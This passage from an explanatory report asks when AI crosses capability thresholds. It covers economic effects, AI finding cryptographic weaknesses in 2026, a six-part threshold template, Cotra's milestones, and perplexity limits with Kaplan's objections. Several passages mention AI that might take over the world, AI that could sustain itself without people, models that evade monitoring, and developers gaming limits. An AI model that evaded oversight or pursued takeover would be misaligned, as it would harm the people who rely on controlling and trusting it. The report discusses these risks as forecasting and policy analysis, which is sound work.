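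Erdil and Barnett are more optimistic about growth than most economists, but they agree that it depends on automating many kinds of work. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), they estimate that research and development accounted for only about a fifth of the growth in American output per hour since 1988. Most of the rest came from more equipment, better management and learning on the job. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labor in general as on research labor. A company with capable AI should therefore earn more by automating ordinary work than by trying to replace leading researchers.

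They still think that AI that completely automated research, and was used for nothing else, would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, a huge change for an economy growing at 2%. GDP also leaves out much of what research achieves. Timothy Taylor, the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, suggests in *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) that better health could matter more than faster growth.

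### The American economy in late 2026

So far, American economic growth looks more like the weak-link forecasts than like an explosion. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Axios, November 2026) reports the government's revised estimate of the annual growth rate and attributes the upward revision partly to business investment in AI. But building a data center adds to GDP even if its AI never makes anyone more productive. Equitable Growth's *What impact is artificial intelligence having on the U.S. labor market* reports that such investment accounted for about half of American growth in the first half of 2025.

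Output per hour is a better measure of whether AI is helping people produce more. In *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026), the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour had risen 2.1% in a year. According to ITIF's *Will AI be the next growth engine* (2025), it grew 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007 and 1.6% a year after that, so the latest figure is above the recent average but slightly below the earlier one.

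Office work shows more sign of change. A study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, described in *1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, November 2026), found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Companies had mostly stopped hiring rather than laid people off. The study lists AI as a possible cause, but AI can't be the whole explanation, because the decline began when language models could do very little office work on their own.

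Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* warns against drawing strong conclusions from any of these figures. Earlier technologies took years or decades to appear in economic data, because businesses first had to change how they worked. The figures for 2026 mostly reflect what companies had done with earlier, weaker models.

Smith, who believes superintelligence has already arrived, suggests possible reasons why it has changed so little. One is bottlenecks, such as slow governments and other institutions. Another is that intelligence has diminishing returns. He quotes François Chollet, who compares making a mind more intelligent to making a ball rounder, where each improvement matters less as the ball approaches a perfect sphere. Smith also quotes a writer who argues that better reasoning fills the gaps between known facts but can't supply new ones, which have to come from contact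 with the world.

If bottlenecks are the problem, AI will have much larger effects as it takes over more kinds of work. If intelligence has diminishing returns, even a very broad AI might give disappointing advice about elections or business strategy, where outcomes are hard for anyone to predict. Both explanations could be true, since mathematics has few bottlenecks and apparently plenty of room for better reasoning.

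Smith thinks AI could raise productivity enormously without becoming much smarter. Businesses can build more of it whenever they like, which isn't true of people. It could also learn the small tricks that skilled workers use but can't describe. His example is the German company Zeiss, which makes mirrors so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its largest bump would be a millimeter high. No single employee knows how the company does it, but sensors throughout a factory might let AI work out and improve such methods. AI may also be able to use patterns in nature too complicated for people to write down as laws.

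Most of these gains would still require ability in many fields, or at least wide adoption. A manufacturer, for example, has to install the sensors, try the AI's suggestions on real machines and throw away the batches that fail.

### Which sciences AI can speed up

A mathematician needs little besides thought and a way to check the result, so AI can speed up nearly the whole job. That helps explain how so many famous problems could be solved within months in 2026 without AGI. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) predicted that mathematics, computer science and computational biology would speed up most, while particle physics and drug development would lag because their experiments are slow or expensive.

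AlphaFold shows how a major advance can have a modest effect on a long process. Suppose working out a protein's shape takes six months of a ten-year drug project. If AlphaFold does it instantly, the project still takes nine and a half years. Benjamin Jones also thinks AlphaFold alone does little to speed up drug design as a whole, although he offers this as an illustration and doesn't measure it. We can't estimate the number of new medicines from the number of protein shapes AlphaFold has predicted, because a company still has to find a safe molecule and test it in people.

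The calculation leaves out projects that would never have started without AlphaFold. If a predicted shape lets a laboratory study a disease it would otherwise have ignored, the benefit is all of that research, rather than six months saved. The calculation also leaves out improvements in quality, such as a better choice of target at the beginning. That might prevent a clinical trial from failing eight years later, which could be worth far more than finishing the first step sooner. Counting approved drugs would eventually capture both effects, but development is so slow that the count will lag years behind the research.

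Erdil and Barnett show that research can require many different skills. They looked at 14 tasks in an American occupational survey's description of medical scientists and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six of them, and for only one of the five most important. The others included handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing studies. Erdil and Barnett conclude that by the time AI can completely replace medical scientists, it will be able to do most other jobs.

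This is a good argument about complete replacement, but AI can speed up scientists' work without replacing them. In the protein experiments Smith described, the automated laboratory supplied the physical skills GPT-5 lacked. How far this can go depends on which experiments a laboratory can automate, and trials in human patients are among the hardest to automate.

Institutions can also be the slowest part of a project. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that the American regulator's key meeting about the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly in part because the law requires 15 days' public notice. A month matters little in a ten-year project, but it would matter a lot if AI cut the rest of the project to a year.

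### Cryptography and strategic power

Weak links slow the benefits of AI, but Charles Jones adds that they may speed up the risks, because damage to one link can stop everything that depends on it. By Amdahl's formula, if AI does 2% of a job 1,000 times faster, the whole job finishes about 2% sooner. If an attacker makes that same part 1,000 times slower, the job takes about 21 times as long. People would find ways around some of the damage, but a bank that can't tell its customers from impostors can't do much else until it fixes that.

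Banks, governments and messaging services rely on a few mathematical methods to keep data private and prove who sent it. In July 2026 AI began to find weaknesses in some methods that cryptographers study. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and another on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use.

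The next findings did concern systems in use. On December 2 the US National Security Agency told the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI and Anthropic advance own cryptography deadlines after finding math weaknesses* (2026). Post-quantum methods are designed to withstand quantum computers and rely on different mathematics from the methods they replace.

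Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI explained the warning in a joint statement. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had promptly reported them to the government. The companies said the findings didn't affect the American post-quantum standards and were not "an immediate threat to the public". But they brought forward the switch of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

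Other organizations reacted before AI had automated any new work for them. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) lists eight large technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, that supported the government's call to make the transition as soon as possible. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, December 2026) reports that the discovery concerned algorithms now in use, and that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed it as new and valid but saw no immediate threat.

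Outsiders can't easily judge how serious the weaknesses are, because the companies named no algorithms and, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, will not publish their methods. *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (Bloomingbit, December 2026) reports that the findings leave one of the main standards in online finance intact. Derek Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, takes the joint statement as a strong sign that no sudden collapse of encryption is coming. The companies also haven't explained how much of the work the models did by themselves.

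Even so, an advance in one branch of mathematics was enough to change the plans of governments and large companies within days, without AI that could run an office or a laboratory. The models were probably broad, like most leading models, but the advance depended on their skill at mathematics. The response still faces the usual bottlenecks. Engineers have to find and replace old cryptography in enormous numbers of programs and devices, and even the two companies that know most about the weaknesses need months to do it.

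In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan disagree about how much such cases matter. Narayanan thinks AI will affect the world gradually because organizations adopt it gradually. Cotra answers that he is thinking about when the last job will be automated, which depends on the most cautious hospitals and law firms. She is more concerned about where the first explosive effects will appear. Harmful uses may come early, because criminals don't wait for regulators or customers to approve.

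Narayanan replied that cybersecurity was in a fairly good state, since defenders can use AI to search for flaws too. He was more worried about pandemics, which governments were badly prepared for even without AI. But he said he would change his mind about dangerous levels of capability if more capable AI began to favor attackers over defenders.

The cryptography findings are mixed evidence on this. Defenders found these weaknesses first, and replacement codes already exist. In a comment that Willison (2026) quoted after the July findings, the cryptographer Matthew Green argued that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was already moving to new ones. But Anthropic and OpenAI pointed out that laboratories outside the United States are doing this research too. A hostile government that found the same weaknesses in secret could use them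 against everyone who had not yet switched.

Software security has produced a similar rush. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies warned in August that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks on hospitals, water plants and other essential services. Some of these companies sell security products, so they had a commercial interest in the warning. The timing is also a forecast, and *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks* gives good reasons to think most criminals will keep using simpler methods.

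A superhuman codebreaker wouldn't give its owner power by itself, because someone still has to intercept the messages, decide which ones matter and act on them. An intelligence agency already has the people and equipment for this, so it could gain a great deal of power from one new skill. A lone criminal with the same model might read some private messages but have little idea how to use them. Strategic power therefore also requires a broad range of skills, but a government's existing staff can supply nearly all of them.

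Having the skill for a short time can also be enough. Economic growth depends on doing useful work year after year, while an attacker who copies a country's diplomatic messages keeps them even after the country replaces its codes. So a lead in a few fields that would barely affect GDP can matter a great deal to an army or a spy agency.

### How early changes affect later ones

If AI can have large effects before AGI, the order of those effects may matter as much as the date of AGI. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes three possible paths in *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025). The paths are illustrations, and Forethought doesn't assign them probabilities.

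On the first path, a silent intelligence explosion, AI has little effect on the world until a breakthrough lets it improve itself very quickly. People then have to deal with superintelligent agents using roughly the institutions that exist today. Preparing to automate safety research would be especially important on this path, and planning for most other effects could wait.

In the second, a turbocharged economy, AI takes on larger and larger tasks across many industries before any such explosion. Some people become extremely rich and many others lose their jobs. By the time AGI arrives, different politicians may be in power and AI may be one of the main things voters care about. Society will also have practice managing autonomous systems through trial and error.

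The third path begins with AI working in the background of the systems people use to find information, make decisions and reach agreements, and changing how they do so. If the AI is trustworthy, governments might understand their situation much better and avoid obvious mistakes when more dangerous systems arrive. If it misleads them, they might be less able to cope than they are now.

Forethought argues that people who plan only for the first path are taking a risk. AI already seems close to being able to cause large changes, and technologies rarely make big jumps. People working today may also have more influence over the early changes, because these are easier to predict and later researchers, human or AI, can work on the later ones. People may also be able to influence the order of these changes. For example, a funder who thought better forecasting tools would help governments handle superintelligence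 could pay for them now.

The paths differ in how much breadth they need. A turbocharged economy needs AI that can do many kinds of work, and the weak-link models suggest this will be slow. A silent explosion might need superhuman skill only at AI research, if neither people nor computing power became the bottleneck. The third path needs AI that people can trust on many subjects, but it doesn't need agents, because advice and forecasts can change people's decisions.

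None of the three paths quite matches 2026. AI has not yet turbocharged the economy, but its effects have not been silent either. One of the clearest changes has been in security, which Forethought includes in its longer list of possible effects but not as a separate path. Because of what unreleased models found, engineers at some of the world's largest companies will spend part of 2027 replacing cryptography, which will remove some of the old weaknesses before any later, more capable system arrives.

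## How to define a threshold that does not require general agency

Someone who planned to replace old encryption only after AGI arrived would have been unprepared for the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026. A forecast or safety rule can avoid this mistake by naming a task and stating how well and at what cost AI must do it. It doesn't have to specify the kind of system, so the same threshold can cover a narrow program, a language model that only answers questions, or a team of agents.

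*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that AI can become very useful or very dangerous without surpassing every human ability, as long as it surpasses enough of them. A threshold has to specify which abilities it requires and how much is enough. Precise definitions matter more as a milestone gets nearer. Ajeya Cotra of METR writes in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that when people expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple their median forecast.

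### The six parts

A threshold needs to specify a task narrower than a whole field. "Superhuman at cybersecurity" might mean writing deceptive emails, finding flaws in software or breaking codes, and an AI could be brilliant at one of these and poor at another. The task should also be what people care about rather than a proxy for it. Researchers once treated chess as a proxy for thinking, then found that a program could win by searching through moves, with no general ability to reason.

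The meaning of "better than people" depends on the comparison group. An AI that matches the median expert mostly makes existing expertise cheaper. One that beats the best expert can solve problems that no individual could, and one that beats a large organization may do things that nobody could afford before. If the threshold doesn't specify the group, a company can call an AI doctor superhuman after testing it against generalists, while a hospital assumes that it beats specialists.

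A threshold also needs a success rate, because a single success can be a fluke. If the threshold had been the first published book by a computer, it would have been met in 1984, when a publisher released a book of odd prose and poetry credited to a program called Racter, even though the book was interesting mainly because of its supposed author. How high the rate should be depends on how much harm a failure does. A surgeon who succeeds 1% of the time is dangerous, but a codebreaker with the same rate may be very successful, since nobody has to act on the failed attempts. If the attempts are independent, 300 of them give a 95% chance of at least one success. The chance is probably lower for copies of the same model, which may well repeat each other's mistakes.

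Cost and speed determine who can use the skill, and for what. Only a few governments could pay $1 billion for one result. If the cost fell fourfold a year, a rate that Genewein and colleagues consider conservative, the same result would cost about $1 million five years later, and many criminals could afford it. A threshold that ignored price would not distinguish between those two dates. Speed can matter just as much, since a perfect forecast of tomorrow's weather is useless if it takes a week to compute.

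If a threshold puts no limit on human input, a good cryptographer with a laptop may already meet it. In the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Claude supplied a crucial idea but Levent Alpöge chose the direction, so whether that counts as AI proving the hypothesis depends on how much help the threshold allows. The threshold should limit both the hours people put in and the expertise they need, because an AI that needs one leading mathematician is harder to use than one that needs ten clerks.

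The last part is the number of copies that can run at once. Suppose an AI checks programs for security flaws as well as a typical professional and takes ten days per program. One copy checks about 36 programs a year, which is about as useful as hiring one more person. Ten thousand copies check 365,000, which is enough to change how safe most software is. The price of a single job doesn't determine how many copies can run, because there may not be enough chips to run more at any price.

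### A worked example for encryption

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and a bank would probably choose different ones from an intelligence agency.

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Task | Given the public description of a widely used cryptographic method, find a new attack that a large government could afford to carry out |
| Comparison group | Finds more such attacks than ten leading cryptographers would in a year |
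| Success rate | At least 5% of the methods that have such a weakness |
| Cost and speed | At most $1 million and 30 days for each method |
| Human input | People choose the method and check the attack, but contribute no mathematical ideas |
| Copies | At least 100 at once |

The task specifies an affordable attack because a relative improvement could be misleading. If the best known attack on a method takes a trillion years, one that is 1,000 times faster still takes a billion years.

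The success rate is the hardest part to measure. A sound cryptographic method has no weakness to find, so a system that finds nothing may be either incompetent or right. Testers therefore need methods with known weaknesses that the system can't have read about. They could use methods that cryptographers broke after the system's training ended, or plant flaws in new methods and keep those flaws secret. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, so testers would need to confirm a good score on them with some real cases.

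A hypothetical system reads the mathematical description of a cipher, works on it for a month and returns an attack that meets every requirement in the table. It can't hold a conversation, recognize a face, understand speech or remember its previous job. Even with full marks for mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory and speed, it would score 40% on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, far short of AGI. It fails OpenAI's definition because it does almost none of the economically valuable work that definition covers. It fails the definitions of Genewein and colleagues and of Morris and colleagues because it is far below the median person on most cognitive tasks. It also fails METR's definition, which requires AI that can do the vast majority of non-physical work, and even the generous standard that Chen and his coauthors set in *Nature*, which requires breadth across several domains.

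The system could have a lot of agency within its field. During the month, it might choose which lines of attack to pursue, run calculations, and abandon approaches that fail, much as a driverless taxi chooses lanes and turns. The threshold allows this agency but does not require it, and it requires none outside cryptography.

An AGI could also exist for years without crossing the threshold. The median person can't break a modern cipher, so an AI at the median human level on nearly every task might not be able to either. Since neither achievement implies the other, a forecaster has to estimate the two dates separately.

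### Proteins, proofs and companies

The same six parts work for very different systems, although the results are not always tidy.

| Part | Protein-structure predictor | General model that proves theorems on request | Team of agents running a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Predict a protein's shape from its sequence | Settle an open problem that someone has stated | Keep a business profitable for three years |
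| Comparison group | Laboratory measurements | Specialists who have tried the problem for years | Similar companies in the same trade |
| Success rate | Most predictions about as accurate as measurements | About 6% fully solved | At least as many survive as among the human-run companies |
| Cost and speed | Far quicker than the months or years a laboratory may take | About three hours and $100 to $1,000 for each result | No more than a human staff would cost |
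| Human input | Choose the protein and use the prediction | State the problem and check the proof | A few hours a month from the owners |
| Copies | As many as the available computers can run | Thousands of problems in one project | Enough to compete across an industry |
| General agency needed? | No | No | Yes, or something close to it |

AlphaFold meets its threshold only if the threshold allows comparison with an instrument instead of with people. Nobody works out a protein's shape by thought alone, so beating the best human guesser would mean very little.

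For theorem proving, the table uses the figures for OpenAI's October release, which show why it helps to state the success rate and the cost together. The model fully solved about one problem in 17. If failures cost as much as successes, each full solution cost between $1,700 and $17,000 with the failures included, which is still much less than paying a specialist for a year. The model therefore passes a threshold for settling stated problems, but it would fail a threshold for mathematical research if that included deciding which problems were worth stating.

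The company is different because, like the drug project, it would keep running into problems that nobody could list in advance, so the task requires something close to general agency. This threshold fits the template, but AI would probably not cross it long before AGI. A narrower business might require less general agency. At the start of 2026, Planned Obsolescence gave running a profitable vending machine as an example of something Claude Opus 4.5 couldn't yet do.

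### Cotra's adequacy, parity and supremacy

Cotra measures how capable AI is by asking what would happen to a sector of the economy if the people left. If everyone stopped farming tomorrow, the tractors would sit idle and output would fall by 100%, however much tractors normally add to the harvest. A sector reaches adequacy when machines can first keep it going on their own, even very badly. At parity, losing the AI would slow the sector more than losing the people. At supremacy, the sector would produce more without people. Chess has already reached supremacy, because a human partner can only make the program play worse.

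In symbols, let *Y*<sub>both</sub> be what people and AI produce together, *Y*<sub>AI</sub> what remains if the people leave, and *Y*<sub>people</sub> what remains if the AI is gone:

$$\text{adequacy: } Y_{\text{AI}} > 0 \qquad \text{parity: } Y_{\text{AI}} > Y_{\text{people}} \qquad \text{supremacy: } Y_{\text{AI}} > Y_{\text{both}}$$

Suppose a laboratory makes 100 advances a year with people and AI together, 30 with AI alone and 20 with people alone. It has reached parity, but it would still lose 70% of its output without its people. Cotra's earlier definition of fully automated AI research was stricter, since it required that removing people slow research by less than 25%. To meet it, this laboratory would have to make more than 75 advances a year with AI alone.

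She applies the milestones to AI research and to AI production, which covers everything needed to make and run AI, including chip factories and power plants. In her 2026 post in Planned Obsolescence, she writes that AI has probably not reached research adequacy, though she wouldn't be totally shocked if it had, and she expects it within a couple of years. Parity could take another couple of years and supremacy could follow within one more, which puts the three at roughly 2028, 2030 and 2031. She expects the last step to be quick because, at parity, the equivalent of millions of researchers would be working on AI instead of thousands. The production milestones would follow as companies used AI in more places and built enough robots for it to operate.

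The research milestones require little ability outside AI research, so AI could reach them before it met most definitions of AGI. Production requires much broader abilities, because it includes mining, electrical engineering and repairing machines. Cotra thinks AI that reached supremacy in production would also beat people at practically any physical contest with a measurable result.

These milestones already contain several parts of the template. They set human input at zero, and they don't need separate figures for cost or copies, because both affect the sector's output. But no company will dismiss all its researchers to test whether a milestone has been met. A company could instead leave agents alone with one project for a few months and compare their progress with that of a team of humans and agents. A trial that short might miss problems that build up over years.

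### Self-sufficient AI

Another of Cotra's milestones is a self-sufficient AI population, which AI would reach well before supremacy in production. AI meets this threshold if, were every person to die suddenly, the AI systems and their robots, mines, factories and power plants could keep making more copies of the AI indefinitely. In Planned Obsolescence, she says she prefers this milestone to "AGI" because phrases such as "virtually all cognitive tasks" lose people's attention and mean different things to different readers. It also bears directly on the danger she studies, since an AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would also destroy itself.

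Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI could exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years. Lee argues in their *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* that physical technology nearly always spreads more slowly than people expect. For example, six years after he watched robots deliver lunches around a university, the company behind them was much bigger, but the robots still weren't everywhere. He also doubts that anyone could quickly restart the world's chip factories from textbooks, because so much of the knowledge is in the heads of particular workers. Cotra answers that companies can profit by training AI on that knowledge, and that future AI will be better at working things out by trial and error.

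Whoever is right, this milestone is far too late to serve as a first warning. Cotra herself calls it "pretty late" and thinks AI might take over the world while it still depended on people for physical work. She suggests weaker versions based on how many people the AI still needs and whether they need expertise. For example, a thousand unskilled workers might wear cameras and earpieces and do whatever the AI told them. Lee thinks something like this could be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but with tens of millions of workers, because places such as a mine in Chile need workers on site.

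### OpenAI's proposal to measure perplexity

A threshold for a named task can miss dangerous abilities that nobody thought to name. A single measure of ability across all fields might cover them. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen.

A language model reads a text piece by piece and gives a probability to each possible next piece. If *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, and *N* is the number of pieces, then

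$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i \qquad\qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

*L* is the pretraining loss, and lower is better. A model that always gave the right piece of text a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. According to *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026), OpenAI measures loss on its own internal source code, where GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99. With natural logarithms, that is a perplexity of about 2.7.

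Pachocki regards most AI techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on enormous amounts of data. If so, measuring the predictor should reveal more than any list of tests. He suggested that AI companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only after they could understand and monitor AI well enough. A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people".

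Perplexity by itself can't show how AI compares with people, because the formula doesn't include human performance or a specific task. Somebody still has to find out what a model with a given loss can do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A perplexity limit could therefore be precise without helping governments predict whether the next model would break encryption.

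### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but found three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

His main objection is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures Kaplan used. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

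| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Mowshowitz finds the same pattern in OpenAI's graph, where loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released nearly three years apart. But he adds that loss has been improving again since GPT-5.3, so it may be a better guide to the next few models than it was to these earlier ones.

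Kaplan also thinks developers could easily cheat. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), they could change how they train a model to make its loss look worse without making the model weaker, at almost no cost. Even honest developers' results would be hard to compare, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. A common limit would require measuring every model's loss on the same text, which no company could have trained on.

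His remaining worry is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to cause misbehavior. Anthropic has evidence that faulty training exercises contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) mentions another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could use the wait to find better ways to train.

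A perplexity limit still has some use despite these objections. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open-weight models with the same perplexity and found that their capability scores still rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models (plausible range 35% to 75%). If leading companies' models behave the same way, a limit could cut the speed of progress by about half at most. Ivanov is unsure that they do, especially if a limit made companies put all their effort into other methods.

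Kaplan would track a capability score taken after all training, along with tests of whether a model can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the results. The capability score would miss a system that could only break codes, because that system would do very badly on an index of many benchmarks. Kaplan's other two measures are closer to the template, since each refers to a particular thing AI might do. Perplexity may be most useful for deciding when to test. A large fall in loss or a new round of reinforcement learning would be a good reason to repeat every test for a named task.

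### Skills that tests miss

A model may fail a test only because the testers didn't know how to bring out the skill. OpenAI's o3, for example, got better at diagnosis when Microsoft had it play a panel of doctors, with no change to the model. Extra training can improve a model further. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki says OpenAI could probably make its models better at mathematical research but gives other work priority. Someone else with access to such a model might put that research first. Testers therefore need the same tools, budget and freedom to retrain the model as its most capable likely user, and the threshold should be somewhat below the level that would do serious harm.

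Tools that are harmless separately can be powerful together. One program might find flaws in software, another might write code that uses them, and a third might locate the computers at risk. Each could pass a safety test that the three together would fail. Testing every combination is impractical, since even 20 tools can form 1,140 groups of three. Evaluators can instead start from the harmful result, list the steps that lead to it, and check which steps no available tool can do. AI crosses the threshold when someone releases a tool for the last missing step, even if that tool looks unremarkable.

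Developers could also game the template. A company that wanted to stay below a limit on human input might pay someone to click "approve" on every decision. Cotra's method handles this well because it is based on what would happen if that person left. Other tricks, such as testing the model with weak prompts or too little computing time, are harder for outsiders to catch, which is a good argument for Kaplan's auditors.

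People may also notice a threshold only after AI has crossed it. Cotra expects this for research adequacy, because nobody would hand research over to AI that could barely do it. She also expects a confusing period before self-sufficiency, when a few people still do scattered jobs across the industry and nobody knows whether the AI could keep it running without them. Secrecy makes thresholds even harder to notice, since a government that broke a widely used cipher would have strong reason to hide it.

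Easier versions of the same task can give some warning. In encryption, AI might first break simplified methods, then proposed methods that nobody uses yet, and finally the methods that protect real systems. Something like this happened in 2026. Anthropic described its attacks on a simplified cipher and a proposed signature method about five months before the news about methods in use. Anthropic and OpenAI may need about that long just to switch their own systems to new methods.

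## What forecasts say about the order and the gap

Most published forecasts give a date for AGI, and some also estimate how long superintelligence will take to follow. The wording of the questions often sets this order in advance, as in the questionnaire that Müller and Bostrom sent out in 2012. Few forecasts name a task as narrow as breaking a widely used cipher.

### Metaculus's questions

Metaculus, a website where the public forecasts events, has two well-known questions about when AGI will arrive. Each replaces the vague term with four tests that a single system must pass.

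| Type of test | "Weakly general" AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a typed Turing test | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges trying to catch it out |
| Knowledge and language | Score 90% on sentences with pronouns that take common sense to interpret | Average 90% on exam questions from many subjects, with at least 75% in each |
| Problem solving | Do as well as the top quarter of students on the SAT mathematics section | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
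| Learning or physical skill | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions |

Neither Metaculus question closely matches the usual definitions of AGI. The weaker one requires an AI to learn an old video game, so a model that could prove the Riemann hypothesis would not qualify until it had also done that. The stronger one requires a robot to assemble a model car, so an AI that surpassed everyone at all mental work but could not handle the car's small parts would be superintelligent in Bostrom's sense without meeting the question's definition of AGI.

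A related question is how many months after AGI the first superintelligence will appear. Superintelligence here means AI that can do anything people could do in 2021 at least as well as the best of them. An AI that can design separate specialists for the tasks also counts, much like Drexler's services that build other services. The answer has to be a number of months after AGI, so a forecaster who expects superintelligence first can't express that view.

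AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) cited a pooled estimate from Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold of a 50% chance that AGI would arrive by 2030. The pooled questions use different tests for AGI, so it is hard to know what the date refers to.

### Every task and every occupation

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers about the same achievement in two ways and got very different dates. One version asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the other asked when machines could do the same for every occupation. AI Futures Project gives the medians as 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

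An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The date for every occupation should therefore be no later than the date for every task, yet it is 69 years later. Perhaps "every task" made people think of the kinds of tasks AI researchers test, while "every occupation" made them think of a nurse or a plumber. The answers also depended heavily on whether people had to estimate the probability of reaching a milestone by a given year or the year when that probability would reach a given level.

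Wording alone produced a 69-year difference, which is far larger than most people's estimates of the gap between AGI and superintelligence. Someone who took an AGI date from one survey and a superintelligence date from another could find either one coming first, even if no respondent predicted that order.

Newer forecasts still vary in how carefully they define AGI. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that LEAP, a panel of experts and experienced forecasters, defines it as AI that beats experts in the top tenth of their field at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times the human cost. In spring 2026, the panel's median forecast for its arrival was 2050. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* predicts "AGI 2027" without defining the term. Some of the 23-year difference between the two forecasts may come from different meanings of AGI.

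### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. The group's later model, published in December 2025, tracks five milestones instead of a single AGI date.

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Replace the entire coding staff of a company trying to build AGI |
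| Superhuman AI Researcher | Do all AI research, making human researchers obsolete |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Lead the company's best researcher by twice as much as that person leads the median one |
| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI | Match or beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | Lead the best people by twice as much as they lead the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

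Only the last two require breadth. A system could meet the definition of a Superintelligent AI Researcher and still be hopeless at law or medicine, which would make it a superintelligence in one field that came before AGI. The model can't be used to estimate how likely this is, because it mainly tracks AI research and estimates general ability from research ability with what its authors call a very rough translation.

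The forecast starts from the trend in METR's time horizons. A time horizon of two hours means that an AI completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model extends the trend to the level at which AI might replace a whole coding staff, then adjusts it for shortages of chips, money or researchers, which could slow it, and for AI's own help with research, which could speed it up. Each doubling may also take less progress than the last, since an AI that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, and steady doubling never reaches infinity.

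Automated coding lets a company run its experiments faster. To become a Superhuman AI Researcher, AI must also acquire research taste, which means choosing good directions and experiments and learning from the results. After that, if AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find, each doubling of ability takes less time than the one before, even with the same computers. Otherwise, progress slows until the company gets more computing power.

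In December 2025, Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, put his median date for the Automated Coder at mid-2032, with a 10% chance that it would come after 2085. He gave superintelligence a 30% chance of following within a year and a 60% chance of following within three.

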